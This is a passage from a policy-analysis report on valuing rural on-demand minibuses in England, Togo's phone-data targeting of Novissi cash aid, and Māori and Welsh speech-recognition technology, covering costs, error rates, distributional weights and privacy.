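Council staff can change the rules the software follows. If passengers accept a 20-minute pick-up window instead of a 10-minute one, more of them can share a vehicle, but too wide a window puts people off. North Lincolnshire split its 337 square miles into two zones to avoid very long trips. Other councils removed stops or made passengers pay in advance, because people who booked weeks ahead sometimes didn't turn up.

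Passengers still rarely share rides. On average, the schemes carried 2.1 passengers for each hour a vehicle was available, ranging from 0.9 in the Staffordshire Moorlands to 3.9 in High Wycombe. Their vehicles drove 77 miles empty for every 100 miles with someone on board. Software can do little to combine trips when passengers live miles apart and are going in opposite directions. A 2019 review of 35 digital schemes in nine countries found no clear evidence that they carried more people per hour than older services booked by phone.

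### Who rode, and what they would have done otherwise

Passengers made 823,490 journeys, about 26% of them on concessionary fares, which are mainly for older and disabled people. The share was the same on ordinary local buses outside the big cities. It was 60% in North Lincolnshire but 5% in West Rushcliffe, where East Midlands Airport was one of the most popular destinations. Across the schemes, 22 of the 47 most popular destinations were bus or rail stops and stations, 13 were town or village centres and five were healthcare sites.

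A survey is a better guide to why people travel than their destinations are, since a trip to a bus station could be for almost anything. For *Transforming Rural Lives*, Chatterjee, Beyazit and colleagues (2025) collected details of 7,802 trips made over three months by 496 people in Essex, Gloucestershire and Nottinghamshire. Of these trips, 56% were to work or education, 16% were for shopping and 13% were for recreation. Among app users in Gloucestershire, 38% had neither a car nor a driving licence, and another 36% had a car but no licence.

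The survey also asked what riders would have done without the service. Respondents said that about two-thirds of their trips would have been impossible. But when asked about their most recent journey, 49% said they would have travelled some other way. Another 32% would have missed something essential, such as a doctor's appointment, and 18% something less important. The answers probably differ because someone who rides to work every day counts once in the second question and dozens of times in the first. Both may overstate dependence on the service, because the researchers reached riders largely through the app, and those who rely on it most had more reason to reply.

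Passenger counts provide a rough check. Chatterjee and colleagues had the most confidence in their data for four areas, and in three of them total bus use grew faster than elsewhere in the county, by 6 to 31 percentage points. In the fourth, in Warwickshire, bus journeys fell by 12% while they rose by 20% in the rest of the county. The Warwickshire area lost some timetabled buses when the minibuses arrived, but so did Wiltshire, where total bus use rose.

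### What a journey costs

Fares brought in an average of £2.01 per journey, including the government's payments for its £2 fare cap where councils reported them. The evaluation doesn't include operating costs, so outsiders have had to estimate the subsidy. Bus and Train User (2026), a transport blog, divided the whole fund by the number of journeys and got £23.55 per journey. That includes £2.6 million for schemes that had not started or had only just started. Without them, the figure is about £20.40. This still includes grants for later years, which inflates it, but omits any money that councils added, which lowers it.

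A second estimate assumes that a minibus and driver cost £40 an hour. With 2.1 passengers an hour, that comes to £19 each. At the same hourly rate, a journey would cost about £10 in High Wycombe and £44 in the Staffordshire Moorlands. Max Sugarman, an industry witness, gave a House of Commons committee more encouraging figures. He said that subsidy per passenger had fallen from £13 on a fixed route to £4 on the on-demand service in Milton Keynes, and from £18 to about £9 in Nottinghamshire.

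The second phase of the evaluation, which will cover value for money, should provide better figures. In May 2026 the Department for Transport's *Evaluation Programme 2026* (2026) listed that phase for publication in 2026 or 2027.

### How the Department for Transport values a journey

Most of the benefit in a transport appraisal usually comes from time saved. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* has separate values for working time and personal time. An hour of commuting was worth about £10 in 2010 prices, and an hour of other personal travel about £4.50. Appraisers raise both values with inflation and incomes, so an hour of other personal travel is worth roughly £7 today.

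Chatterjee and colleagues give the example of a trip in Surrey from Capel to Leith Hill, which takes 20 minutes and costs £4 by on-demand minibus. On ordinary buses it takes 70 minutes, with one change, and costs £6. A passenger who would have gone anyway saves 50 minutes, worth about £5.80, and £2 in fares, or nearly £8 in total.

Appraisers use the "rule of a half" for people who travel only because of the minibus. Some almost made the trip before and gain nearly the full £8, while others find it only just worth making now and gain almost nothing. The average gain is about half, or £4.

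The rule works well for small improvements but badly for someone who had no bus, because she had no earlier journey to save time on and £4 is a poor measure of the value of being able to take a job. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A4.1 Social Impact Appraisal* therefore treats accessibility, such as being able to reach work or a surgery, as a separate heading. Officials usually grade these effects on a scale from large benefit to large harm instead of pricing them. The department has tried to price them, commissioning *Valuing the social impacts of public transport* (2013), a study of what people gain from reaching services they could not otherwise easily get to.

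Beyazit, Chatterjee and Johnson, the researchers behind the three-county survey, give a newer estimate in *Reflections on ‘Capturing the Social Value of DRT’ webinar*. They put the social value of a supported return trip at £12.60 to £17.80, depending on the county. Most of it comes from jobs, recreation and fewer missed health service appointments. The employment part is the hardest to defend because of HM Treasury's displacement assumption. However, that assumption fits a building project better than a bus that brings an extra worker within reach of vacancies.

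TAG Unit A4.1 also covers option values and non-use values (called existence value in the first section). They matter when a scheme substantially changes the transport available to people, such as when a village gains or loses its only bus. *Buses and the Economy II* (2014) surveyed households in three Shropshire market towns and found that they valued having their hourly buses to Shrewsbury at an average of £2.50 a week, on top of the value of the trips they made.

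### One village, with and without option value

If the 700 people in a village of 300 households rode as often as people in the South Ollerton scheme in Nottinghamshire did, about once a year each, they would make about 700 journeys a year, or 350 return trips. At a subsidy of £20 a journey, the public would pay about £14,000 a year for the village's share of the service.

| What the appraisal counts | Benefit per year | Benefit divided by subsidy |
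|---|---|---|
| Time saved, at 50 minutes a journey | £4,100 | 0.29 |
| Social value of the trips, instead of time | £4,400 to £6,200 | 0.32 to 0.45 |
| Social value of the trips, plus option and non-use value | £43,400 to £45,200 | 3.1 to 3.2 |

Including option and non-use value makes the service count as a very good use of public money instead of a poor one. This value makes up nearly nine-tenths of the total in the last row, because all 300 households count towards it and hardly anyone rides.

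However, the £2.50 is probably too high for this village. Households in Shropshire were valuing an hourly bus with a timetable, while almost half of the booking attempts on the Rural Mobility Fund schemes did not lead directly to a journey, though some of those people rebooked at another time. Appraisers can avoid relying on the £2.50 by calculating the switching value, as in the interpreting example. The service breaks even if each household values having it at between 50p and 61p a week.

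Appraisers must also decide which households to include. The North Lincolnshire scheme covers the whole council area, which has about 184,000 people in roughly 80,000 households. At £2.50 a week per household, the option and non-use value of its four minibuses would be about £10 million a year, or more than £550 per journey. Most of those households live in or near Scunthorpe or another town and would not pay £130 a year for four minibuses. The total is meaningless unless it covers only places where the service substantially changes people's transport options.

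Non-use value can also overlap with the value of trips. A retired couple who drive might pay £1 a week so that their neighbour can get to dialysis. If they care only about her welfare, the trip value already includes her gain. Adding the couple's £1 would count that gain twice, and a consistent appraiser would also have to include their concern about the taxes she pays for the bus. If they want to live in a village that still has a bus, that is a separate benefit. To keep the two apart, the survey described in *Survey and Interview Data From Rural Areas With Demand Responsive Transport Services* (Chatterjee, Beyazit Ince and Johnson, 2026) asked residents how much they valued the service being there for others, as distinct from using it themselves.

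### What other budgets would pay if the bus stopped

Japanese towns have a similar problem, with falling passenger numbers and councils short of money for subsidies. *Value Created by Public Transportation in Terms of Cost Cuts* (Nishimura, Doi and Kita, 2014) measures what public transport saves the rest of society. In this method, known as the cross-sector effect, analysts assume the bus has stopped and work out what each sector would have to spend on replacements, such as taxis for patients, a school bus, or home visits to people who can no longer reach a day centre. They add up the cheapest workable options and subtract the current subsidy. *Study of Regional Public Transportation System Evaluation Methodology Based on Cross-Sector Effects* (Todoroki, Koyanagi and Yanagisawa) applies this comparison to the city of Iiyama. *Proposal for Quantitatively Assessing the Social Value of Local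 Public Transportation* (Uemura, Kan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a model of how buses affect health care, welfare and other sectors.

Suppose that in the imaginary village, 190 of the 350 return trips are made by one fourteen-year-old going to school, 60 are to hospital and 100 are for shopping. Without the bus, the council pays for a school taxi at £40 a day (£7,600), the health service sends transport at £50 a trip (£3,000), and the council pays a helper £25 a time to do the shopping (£2,500). The bus therefore saves public services £13,100, almost as much as its £14,000 subsidy.

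These invented savings are not equally certain. English councils have a legal duty to get eligible children to school, so without the bus the council would have to spend the £7,600. The health service provides transport only for patients who qualify on medical grounds. Others would ask a neighbour for a lift or miss the appointment, and neither would appear in any budget. If only the school taxi saving is certain, the bus saves little more than half its cost. The total may also be too high if one vehicle could do the work of several, for example if the school taxi could also drop a patient at the hospital.

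Adding the cross-sector total to the value of the trips would count some benefits twice. The estimate of £12.60 to £17.80 already includes health service savings from fewer missed appointments, and Beyazit and colleagues warn that their figures are not necessarily additional to time savings. Analysts can avoid double counting by asking what would happen to each trip if the bus stopped. If a public body would replace the trip, the passenger still gets there, and the benefit of the bus is the avoided cost of the replacement. If nobody would replace it, the benefit is what the trip is worth to the passenger.

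In the village, the 190 school trips are worth £7,600 on this basis, and the other 160 are worth £2,000 to £2,800. Together they equal 69% to 75% of the subsidy, roughly double the share from trip values alone. The value each household would need to place on having the service falls to 23p to 28p a week.

### Automated vehicles

A driver is a large part of the cost of a minibus that carries two people an hour. If the driver costs £18 an hour, that is £9 per journey. The Department for Transport's guidance on *Demand responsive transport* covers services ranging from volunteer dial-a-ride to automated vehicles that people can summon. Kasugai, a city in Aichi Prefecture in Japan, regularly runs an automated service in its Ishiodai area. Measured by its cross-sector effect, the service is worth more than a bookable taxi service or no service.

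Blind people with guide dogs have a further reason to want a driverless taxi, because no driver can turn them away. In September 2025 the US Department of Justice sued Uber, alleging that its drivers routinely refused passengers with guide dogs or folding wheelchairs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, lets passengers sound the car's horn to help them find it, and its app gives walking directions to the pick-up point.

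The remaining difficulties are mostly at the start and end of the ride. A driver can get out, call a passenger's name and guide her to the door, whereas a driverless car may stop on the far side of a parked van. Wheelchair users who cannot transfer to a car seat need a ramp, and often someone to fasten the chair. In 2025 Waymo sent these passengers a van with a human driver. In Grand Rapids, Minnesota, a rural on-demand service with automated minivans, some with ramps, started in 2022 with a staff member on board. It took bookings by phone and app. Scotland's automated bus across the Forth had two staff on board, and the operator ended it in February 2025 because too few people used it.

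In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 set up a permit scheme for automated passenger services. Before granting a permit, the authority must consider whether granting it is likely to improve understanding of how to design and provide such services for older or disabled passengers. This duty does not require every vehicle to have a ramp. Permit holders must publish reports that cover what they have done to meet those passengers' needs. A permit also frees the operator from much of the ordinary law on taxis, private hire cars and buses, so whether a wheelchair user can board will depend heavily on the conditions that officials attach to the permit.

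### People whom the app and the missing driver leave out

However, the people with the fewest alternatives may be the least able to use a service that depends on a smartphone. Passengers made 87% of bookings on the Rural Mobility Fund schemes by app and 11% by phone. Four of the five schemes with the highest share of phone bookings were also among the five with the highest share of journeys on concessionary fares. In the three-county survey, between 21% and 27% of people who knew about the service but had not tried it said they weren't sure how to use it.

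A phone line helps, but callers are still at a disadvantage to app users. They get a call before the minibus arrives, but someone waiting to go home without a smartphone cannot see that it is running late. App users also find it easier to book a block of trips, which matters when vehicles are full. In Surrey, a lack of vehicles accounted for 82% of unfulfilled bookings.

Keeping the phone line costs little compared with the rest of the service. The government's digital framework gives illustrative costs of £4 by phone and 25p online. At those costs, taking 11% of bookings by phone adds about 40p to the average cost of a journey that already needs a subsidy of around £20. A council that closed the line to save money would reduce access for a group the subsidy is largely meant to help.

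Replacing the driver is harder. In feedback that Leicestershire collected through its app, 60% of the good experiences related to things like the driver's manner, punctuality, safe driving and attention to passengers' needs, though drivers also accounted for 31% of the bad ones. An attendant on every automated minibus would cost about as much as the driver, which would eliminate the saving. Sending an attendant only when a passenger asks for one would keep most of the saving, but passengers who ask shouldn't have to book days earlier than everyone else.

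Officials could check this by comparing passengers who need help with those who don't, looking at how often their requests succeed and how long they wait. The booking software already logs failed requests. But most of the suppliers did not collect passengers' age or other personal details, so few councils could tell whose requests had failed.

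## Cash aid in Togo, targeted with phone data

In March 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, closed the borders and locked down the main cities. About 90% of Togolese workers have informal jobs, such as street vending, hairdressing or driving a taxi, and many lost their income at once. The government decided to send them cash, but it had no register of poor households, and its last census, in 2011, had not collected data on wealth.

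A small team built the programme, called Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewe language), in about ten days. It ran entirely by phone and worked on the most basic handset. According to *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021), an applicant enrolled by dialling a short code and typing in her surname, her voter card number and a second code that appeared only on the card. The second code stopped fraudsters from enrolling with details from the voter lists still hanging in polling stations. If she qualified, the system credited her mobile money account, which works much like a simple bank account run by a phone company. Postal workers went round the markets exchanging the credit for cash. By March 2021 Novissi had paid 819,972 people about $23.9 million.

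At first officials chose recipients by where they lived and the occupation on their voter registration. In autumn 2020 officials and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, wanted to reach the rural poor. They had enough money for about 29% of people in the areas they chose.

### From satellite images to a score for each phone

In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the two-step method they developed with the government.

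The first step was to find the poorest areas. An existing machine-learning model, trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries, had used satellite images to estimate the wealth of each 2.4 km square of Togo. The researchers averaged these estimates within each canton, the smallest administrative unit, giving more weight to populated squares. The government then made the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons eligible.

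The second step chose people within those cantons:

1. In September 2020 the national statistics institute surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers about their households and possessions.
2. The researchers converted the answers into an estimate of daily consumption, using a formula fitted to an earlier survey that had recorded what households spent. Economists call such a formula a proxy means test.
3. They linked each respondent to up to about 1,000 statistics from phone company records, such as how often she called at night, where she called from and how much mobile money she moved.
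4. They trained a model to predict the consumption estimate from those statistics, then used it to score every subscriber in the country.

People in the 100 cantons qualified if their score was below $1.25 a day. Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months. The government had paid women more from the start of Novissi, partly because they had fewer job opportunities and lower incomes.

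### Exclusion and inclusion errors

A rule makes an exclusion error when it leaves out a poor person and an inclusion error when it pays a better-off person. Aiken and colleagues had each rule pick 29% of people and counted the poorest 29% as poor, so every poor person missed meant one better-off person paid, and the two error rates were equal. They also simulated a national programme using data on 4,171 households from the earlier survey.

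| Rule for choosing 29% of people | Poor people missed, rural programme | Poor people missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's first rule | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupation, farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
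| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Full register with a proxy means test | no data | 37% |

Among 1,000 rural subscribers, 290 count as poor. The phone model would find about 136 of them, more than choosing by prefecture (113) or by lottery (87), though it would still miss more than half. Novissi's first rule did worse than a lottery, but it was meant to help people who had lost work in the lockdown, and they were not always the poorest. The phone model missed about 35% more poor people than a full register would have. Togo could not have built a register during a lockdown, however, and the comparison favors the register because the researchers tested its formula on the same survey they had fitted it to.

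The rural column is less reliable than it looks. The survey of subscribers did not record consumption, so "poor" there means poor according to the formula, which explains 48% of the variation in consumption across the country. A version fitted only to rural households explained 17%. The formula also uses the prefecture where someone lives, and the phone model's inputs include where people make calls, so some of the match between them may come from shared geography. Weak formulas are common. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025), which covers nine African countries, reports that predictions explained between about 12% of the variation in Ethiopia and 50% in Burkina Faso, and that machine learning did no better overall than ordinary regression.

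Inclusion errors were also fairly mild. In the surveyed rural population, 76% lived on less than $1.90 a day, the international poverty line at the time, so most people paid by mistake were poor too.

### What the payments did, and how long a model lasts

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the aid's effects on 49,083 people who had qualified and registered. The programme paid 27,673 of them from the start. The other 21,410 received the same total from June 2021, without knowing beforehand that it was coming.

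Interviewers phoned a sample of both groups in May 2021. Those who had received money, about $70 each in total, scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on food security, 0.07 higher on mental health and 0.04 higher on how well-off they felt. These gains are small, since an improvement of 0.06 moves someone from 50th place in a group of 100 to about 48th. Other pandemic schemes had similar effects, though most of them paid more. Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024) pooled 114 studies in *Unconditional Cash Transfers* and found average gains on nine of twelve outcomes, including income, schooling and children's height.

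*Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary from the research network J-PAL, adds that the gains in food security and mental health were larger in the northern Savanes region, which also received a separate payment. Women gained no more than men, although they received about 15% more money.

Everyone in the trial had qualified through the phone model, so the trial shows that the payments helped these people, but not whether they gained more than people chosen by place or occupation would have.

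Aiken and colleagues also tried to estimate the aid's effects from phone records instead of surveys, which would have been much cheaper, but could not reproduce the survey results. Phone records are a reasonable guide to how poor someone generally is, but a bad one to whether she has enough to eat this month. This is a serious weakness for emergency aid, because a lockdown or a flood can impoverish people who were recently doing well.

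Models also go out of date. When the researchers used a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old, the share of recipients who were poor fell by 10–14%, nearly as much as the gain from targeting by phone data instead of by location. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so their owners would have had no score. A government has to pay for a new survey each time it reuses the method.

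The satellite step has similar problems. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) found that maps scored worse on districts left out of the training data than on a random sample of places. Such maps usually predict an index of household possessions, which identified only 17 of the 25 districts poorest by consumption. In Togo, the correlation between the satellite map and surveyed consumption was 0.57 across cantons, so some poor cantons probably fell outside the chosen 100.

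### Why $10 is not always worth $10

An appraisal that counts cash aid at face value can't show who should get it. Each payment costs taxpayers as much as it benefits recipients, so the two cancel out and leave only the cost of running the programme. The targeting rule that was cheapest to run would therefore rank first, however badly it chose people.

Economists correct for this with distributional weights. They assume that an extra dollar is worth less the more someone already has, and multiply each recipient's gain by

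weight = (median income ÷ recipient's income)^e

where e sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. With e = 1.3, someone on half the median has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5, so $10 paid to her counts as about $25. Someone on twice the median has a weight of 0.41, and the same $10 counts as about $4.

HM Treasury sets e at 1.3 in the February 2026 Green Book. It applies the formula to a group's median income, adjusted for household size, and requires officials to show the weighted and unweighted figures together. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* used 1.0 for what is in theory the same quantity, while listing estimates as high as 1.5. It is hard to see why an extra pound should lose value faster in one calculation than in the other. Raising e from 1.0 to 1.5 raises the weight for someone on half the median income from 2.0 to 2.8. Aiken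 and colleagues (2022) set e at 3, following earlier research on aid, which gives the same person a weight of 8.

The example below uses invented numbers to compare two ways of choosing who receives aid, each with a budget of $1 million. Choosing by location is cheap to run. Choosing by phone data costs more because it requires a survey and analysts, but more of the money reaches poor people.

| Rule (invented figures) | Running costs | Cash paid out | Share to people on half the median, the median, and twice the median | Weighted value of the cash (e = 1.3) |
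|---|---|---|---|---|
| By place | $50,000 | $950,000 | 30%, 50%, 20% | $1.25 million |
| By phone data | $120,000 | $880,000 | 50%, 40%, 10% | $1.47 million |

Choosing by place is better by $70,000 without weights, but choosing by phone data is better by about $217,000 once the weights are applied. Phone data becomes the better choice when e rises above roughly 0.4, which is far below any of the Treasury's estimates, so the debate over the exact value of e doesn't affect the choice here. It would if the phone rule cost much more or chose recipients only slightly better.

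The weights are accurate only for small gains. For someone living on $1.25 a day who kept all of it, Novissi's monthly payment increased spending by at least a third, so the last dollar of the payment was worth less to her than the first. Aiken and colleagues accounted for this by calculating each person's welfare with and without the payment.

### People without a phone, a card or a score

The model was the last of several hurdles a poor person had to clear to get the money. In the 2018–19 survey, 71% of men in rural areas owned a phone but only 33% of women did. Applicants could borrow a phone, but they needed their own SIM card and a voter card, which around 87% of adults had. Roughly 40% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. Of the registered SIM cards, 27% had not been used for a call or text in the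 preceding months, so the model had no data to score. Some people had probably bought these cards just to apply.

The people missing from the phone data tended to be poorer. Households that gave the surveyors no phone number lived on an average of $1.75 a day per person, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) describes the same problem in Afghanistan, where adding survey answers to phone data improved accuracy but still left out households without phones.

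Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. Like Amsterdam's test of a welfare-fraud model, theirs compared groups, but it covered only households with phone records, so it left out rural women without phones.

An estimated 174,425 voters in the 100 cantons would fall below the cut-off. After three months, 49,083 eligible people had registered, or about 28%. In August 2020, the government opened Novissi to nearly every adult in Soudou, a canton under lockdown, and reached 85% of them. Soudou was only one canton, with about 5,700 recipients, but people may well be more willing to apply, and to help their neighbours apply, when they know that everyone qualifies.

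### The price of everyone's phone records

The records from Togo's two phone companies covered 5.83 million numbers and included who called whom, when, for how long and through which mast. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) lists what the companies store about each mobile money payment, including the amount and the balances of both sender and recipient. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes, kept the data on secure servers and asked survey respondents for consent before linking their records. They did not ask for consent from the millions of other subscribers whom the model scored, most of whom never applied for aid. They also acknowledged that outsiders can often identify some of the people in coded records.

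The comparison of rules includes no figure for this loss of privacy. A rough switching value shows how large the loss would have to be to change the choice of rule. On a budget of $4 million, about what the rural programme had, choosing by phone data instead of by prefecture moves 8% of the money, or $320,000, to people among the poorest. Suppose a dollar counts as $2.50 with them and $1 with the people who would otherwise have got it. The gain is then $480,000, or about 8 cents per phone number. Choosing by prefecture would have been the better rule if the average subscriber would have paid more than that to keep her records out of the analysis. Even 8 cents probably overstates the gain, since most of the people who lost out were poor too.

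### Better predictions or more recipients

A government with extra money for such a programme can spend it on choosing people more accurately or on paying more of them. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares the two options using the prediction-access ratio. This is the extra share of the worst-off that the programme would find by reaching slightly more people, divided by the extra share it would find with slightly better predictions. Reaching more people is the better use of the money if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of the better predictions, is below the ratio.

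They proved, for a simple model with bell-shaped distributions, that the ratio is at least 1 whenever predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in people's circumstances and the programme can reach no more people than it is trying to find. Better prediction helps most when a government's predictions explain almost none of that variation or nearly all of it. They found a similar pattern in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers.

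Their formula fits Togo surprisingly well. The phone scores had a correlation of 0.41 with estimated consumption, so they explained about 17% of its variation. For a programme that pays 29% of people and aims to reach the poorest 29%, the formula predicts that it will reach 47% of them, which is what Aiken and colleagues measured. Paying 39% of people would raise that share to 59%, while improving the predictions until they explained 27% of the variation would raise it to 52%. Before rounding, the gain from paying more people is about 2.1 times the gain from better predictions.

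Paying $70 each to another tenth of the 154,238 registered people would cost about $1.1 million. On this measure, improving the predictions would be a better use of money if it cost less than about $500,000. But the measure leaves out the benefit to anyone outside the poorest 29%. About a third of the extra recipients would be among the poorest 29%, and most of the rest would still be poor by international standards. Counting the benefit to them strengthens the case for paying more people.

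The usual way to get better predictions is to send interviewers to every household. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of choosing recipients in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households. A proxy means test based on household visits was the most accurate, followed by phone data and then by meetings at which villagers ranked their neighbours. Because visits are expensive, phone data did more good per dollar when the budget was small relative to the number of households to check. The paper estimates that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

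When the budget is fixed, paying everyone can do less good than targeting. In Aiken and colleagues' simulation, dividing $4 million equally among all 154,238 registrants gave them $26 each and did less good than any of the targeting methods, provided that officials set the number of recipients and the size of the payment well. The case for paying everyone in poor areas is mainly a case for a bigger budget, since paying $70 to each of the 528,562 voters in the 100 cantons would have cost $37 million, about nine times as much.

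Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, argue more generally that the budget matters as much as the model. They show that a strict ranking can produce large gaps between groups even if officials treat everyone of the same rank alike, and that the gaps can become extreme as money runs short. Their example uses figures from homeless shelters in a large North American city. If the city houses families before single adults and has homes for 5% of people, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of others get one, because more of the refugees are in families. An official sees a gap of about one percentage point, but a single man in a shelter sees that refugees have about a 26% better chance than non-refugees like him. If the city instead reserves 70% of homes for families and 30% for single adults, refugees' advantage falls to 13%. Moon and Guha warn against treating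 an efficient ranking as a reason to cut the budget, since scarcity makes the gaps so wide.

Togo used a strict ranking, so a subscriber just above the cut-off got nothing. It could have reserved part of the money for adults with no phone or no score, and asked community leaders to name them. The Bangladesh results suggest that such a list would have been less accurate than the phone model, but it could have included people the model could not rank.

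## Speech technology for Māori and Welsh speakers

Unlike Togo's cash payments, a transcript of what a Māori elder said on the radio thirty years ago has no face value. Hardly anyone would pay for it, although her descendants may care about it a great deal. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built software that produces such transcripts for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Five local tribes collectively own the station. The state suppressed te reo for decades, and at the 2023 census about 214,000 people, some 4% of the population, could speak it.

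### Building the recogniser

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 and kept its interviews with native speakers. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) describes how staff digitised thousands of hours of audio and then found that transcribing it by hand took far too long. Speech recognition would be quicker, but the software is trained on labelled speech (recordings paired with the correct text), and very little existed in te reo.

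In 2018 the station won a government grant from the Ka Hao Fund and asked Māori speakers to record themselves. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reported that the station collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. The station credits the trust it had built as a tribal broadcaster.

RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019), from New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported a later, larger government award of NZ$13 million over seven years to Te Hiku and its partner, Dragonfly Data Science. The money was for Papa Reo, a platform that also covers New Zealand English and Pacific languages. It came from a NZ$49 million science fund that also pays for research on fish farming and environmental data, according to the business ministry MBIE's page *Data Science platform*.

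Developers usually judge a recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of words it got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reported that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27% to 10% as the team moved to a newer design and increased the training audio from about 400 hours to 5,000.

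Te Hiku told the ministry that its 2023 model was at least 50% more accurate than those of Meta and OpenAI. Commercial systems have improved since. ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech software in 99 languages, reports a 15.6% error rate on Māori for its own system, against 36.5% for OpenAI's Whisper. It used different recordings from Te Hiku's, so its 15.6% is not directly comparable with Te Hiku's 10%.

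### A lower error rate and a worse transcript

Te Hiku's speech recogniser used to lose text when one speaker took over from another. The team trained a new version to fix this, and the error rate improved, but the language specialists who read the transcripts found a new spelling problem. Many native speakers in the north pronounce "wh" as "h", so they say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen). Earlier versions had always spelled such words correctly, whereas the new one turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish.

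The new version also confused *ko* and *kua*, two words that can begin a sentence. The team was willing to release it anyway because the result was still grammatical, but refused to release a recogniser that failed on the dialect of the tribes who own the station, whatever its error rate. The engineers suspected that 930 hours of added English had caused the software to write every "h" sound as an "h". They added about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and more than 500 hours of synthetic audio that switches between the languages, which fixed the dialect problem and lowered the error rate again.

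An error rate is an average over all the words in a test, so it can improve overall while getting worse for a few speakers. In this case it got worse for elderly native speakers, whose recordings were the reason for starting the project. A company that looked only at the error rate would have released the faulty version.

### Guarded data and open data

Te Hiku doesn't release its recordings openly. It regards itself as their guardian rather than their owner, and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Under the licence, any benefit from the data goes back to the people it came from, and Māori custom governs requests to use the data.

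Wales has done nearly the opposite. Under a 2011 law, Welsh ministers set standards that require many public bodies to offer services in Welsh, so the government itself needs the tools. It funds Bangor University and others to build them and gives most of the results away. In 2024 it announced a data partnership with OpenAI and pointed out that the technology it funds is free for anyone to use, including OpenAI. In September 2026 it agreed to give data and expertise to Cosine, a London company, to help its Lumen model get better at Welsh. Peters (2026) noted in *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again* that this closely resembled the earlier deal.

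Releasing Welsh public data for free gets tools to Welsh speakers sooner, and one company's use of a recording doesn't stop others from using it. But free release also gives up most of the government's bargaining power. OpenAI and Cosine can each improve their products with the data and then charge Welsh public bodies for them.

### What people use the tools for

Te Hiku's main tools are Kaituhi, which transcribes audio, and Rongo, an app that listens to learners and corrects their pronunciation in private. In 2024 RNZ agreed to supply archive recordings to improve the transcription and planned to use the software in its own work. Large companies have started to ask for help too. Tukaki (2026) reported in *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* that Google worked with the Māori Language Commission on how Google Maps pronounces place names.

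In Wales, Microsoft Teams can now transcribe a meeting held in Welsh and English at once. Government press officers use Trawsgrifiwr, Bangor's transcription tool, so that colleagues who don't speak Welsh can read what a minister said in a Welsh interview. A person checks the text first. Pupils with sight loss can download two Welsh synthetic voices for their screen readers. The Lleisiwr service lets people who are about to lose their speech to motor neurone disease or throat cancer keep communicating in Welsh.

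The need is greatest in health care. Llais, which represents patients in Wales, cites figures showing that 27% of people can speak Welsh but only 12.6% of GPs report Welsh skills at a higher or proficient level. Using a speech recogniser with a 10% error rate to fill that gap would be risky, because it may get the name of a drug wrong.

There is little evidence of what this work has changed. Welsh Government's *Welsh language technology and artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the year to March 2026, counts outputs such as nearly half a million pairs of English and Welsh sentences and over a million visits to a Welsh map. Sentence pairs don't show progress towards the government's aims of reaching a million speakers by 2050 and doubling the share of people who use Welsh daily. Te Hiku's yearly updates to the ministry describe accuracy, new tools and awards, but don't give the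 number of users. A staggered rollout of Welsh transcription across departments could show whether staff hold more meetings in Welsh once they have it.

### Why companies supply too little

Building a good speech recogniser costs roughly the same for a small language as for a large one. The NZ$13 million for Papa Reo comes to about NZ$61 for each of the 214,000 Māori speakers, whereas the same amount would be less than a cent for each of the world's 1.5 billion English speakers.

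Nearly all speakers of te reo Māori and Welsh also speak English, so a bank whose phone system understands only English loses hardly any customers, as callers switch to English. Each switch matters little to the caller, but it makes Māori or Welsh slightly less useful to its other speakers, and neither the caller nor the bank takes that into account. This is an externality like those of the interpreting line, and it builds up over generations.

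Multilingual AI models have weakened the cost argument for public funding, since a company that already covers 98 languages can add another cheaply. Te reo Māori speakers can now buy a passable speech recogniser that no company would have offered in 2018. Companies still have little reason to pay specialists to check a northern dialect, so public money matters most for quality.

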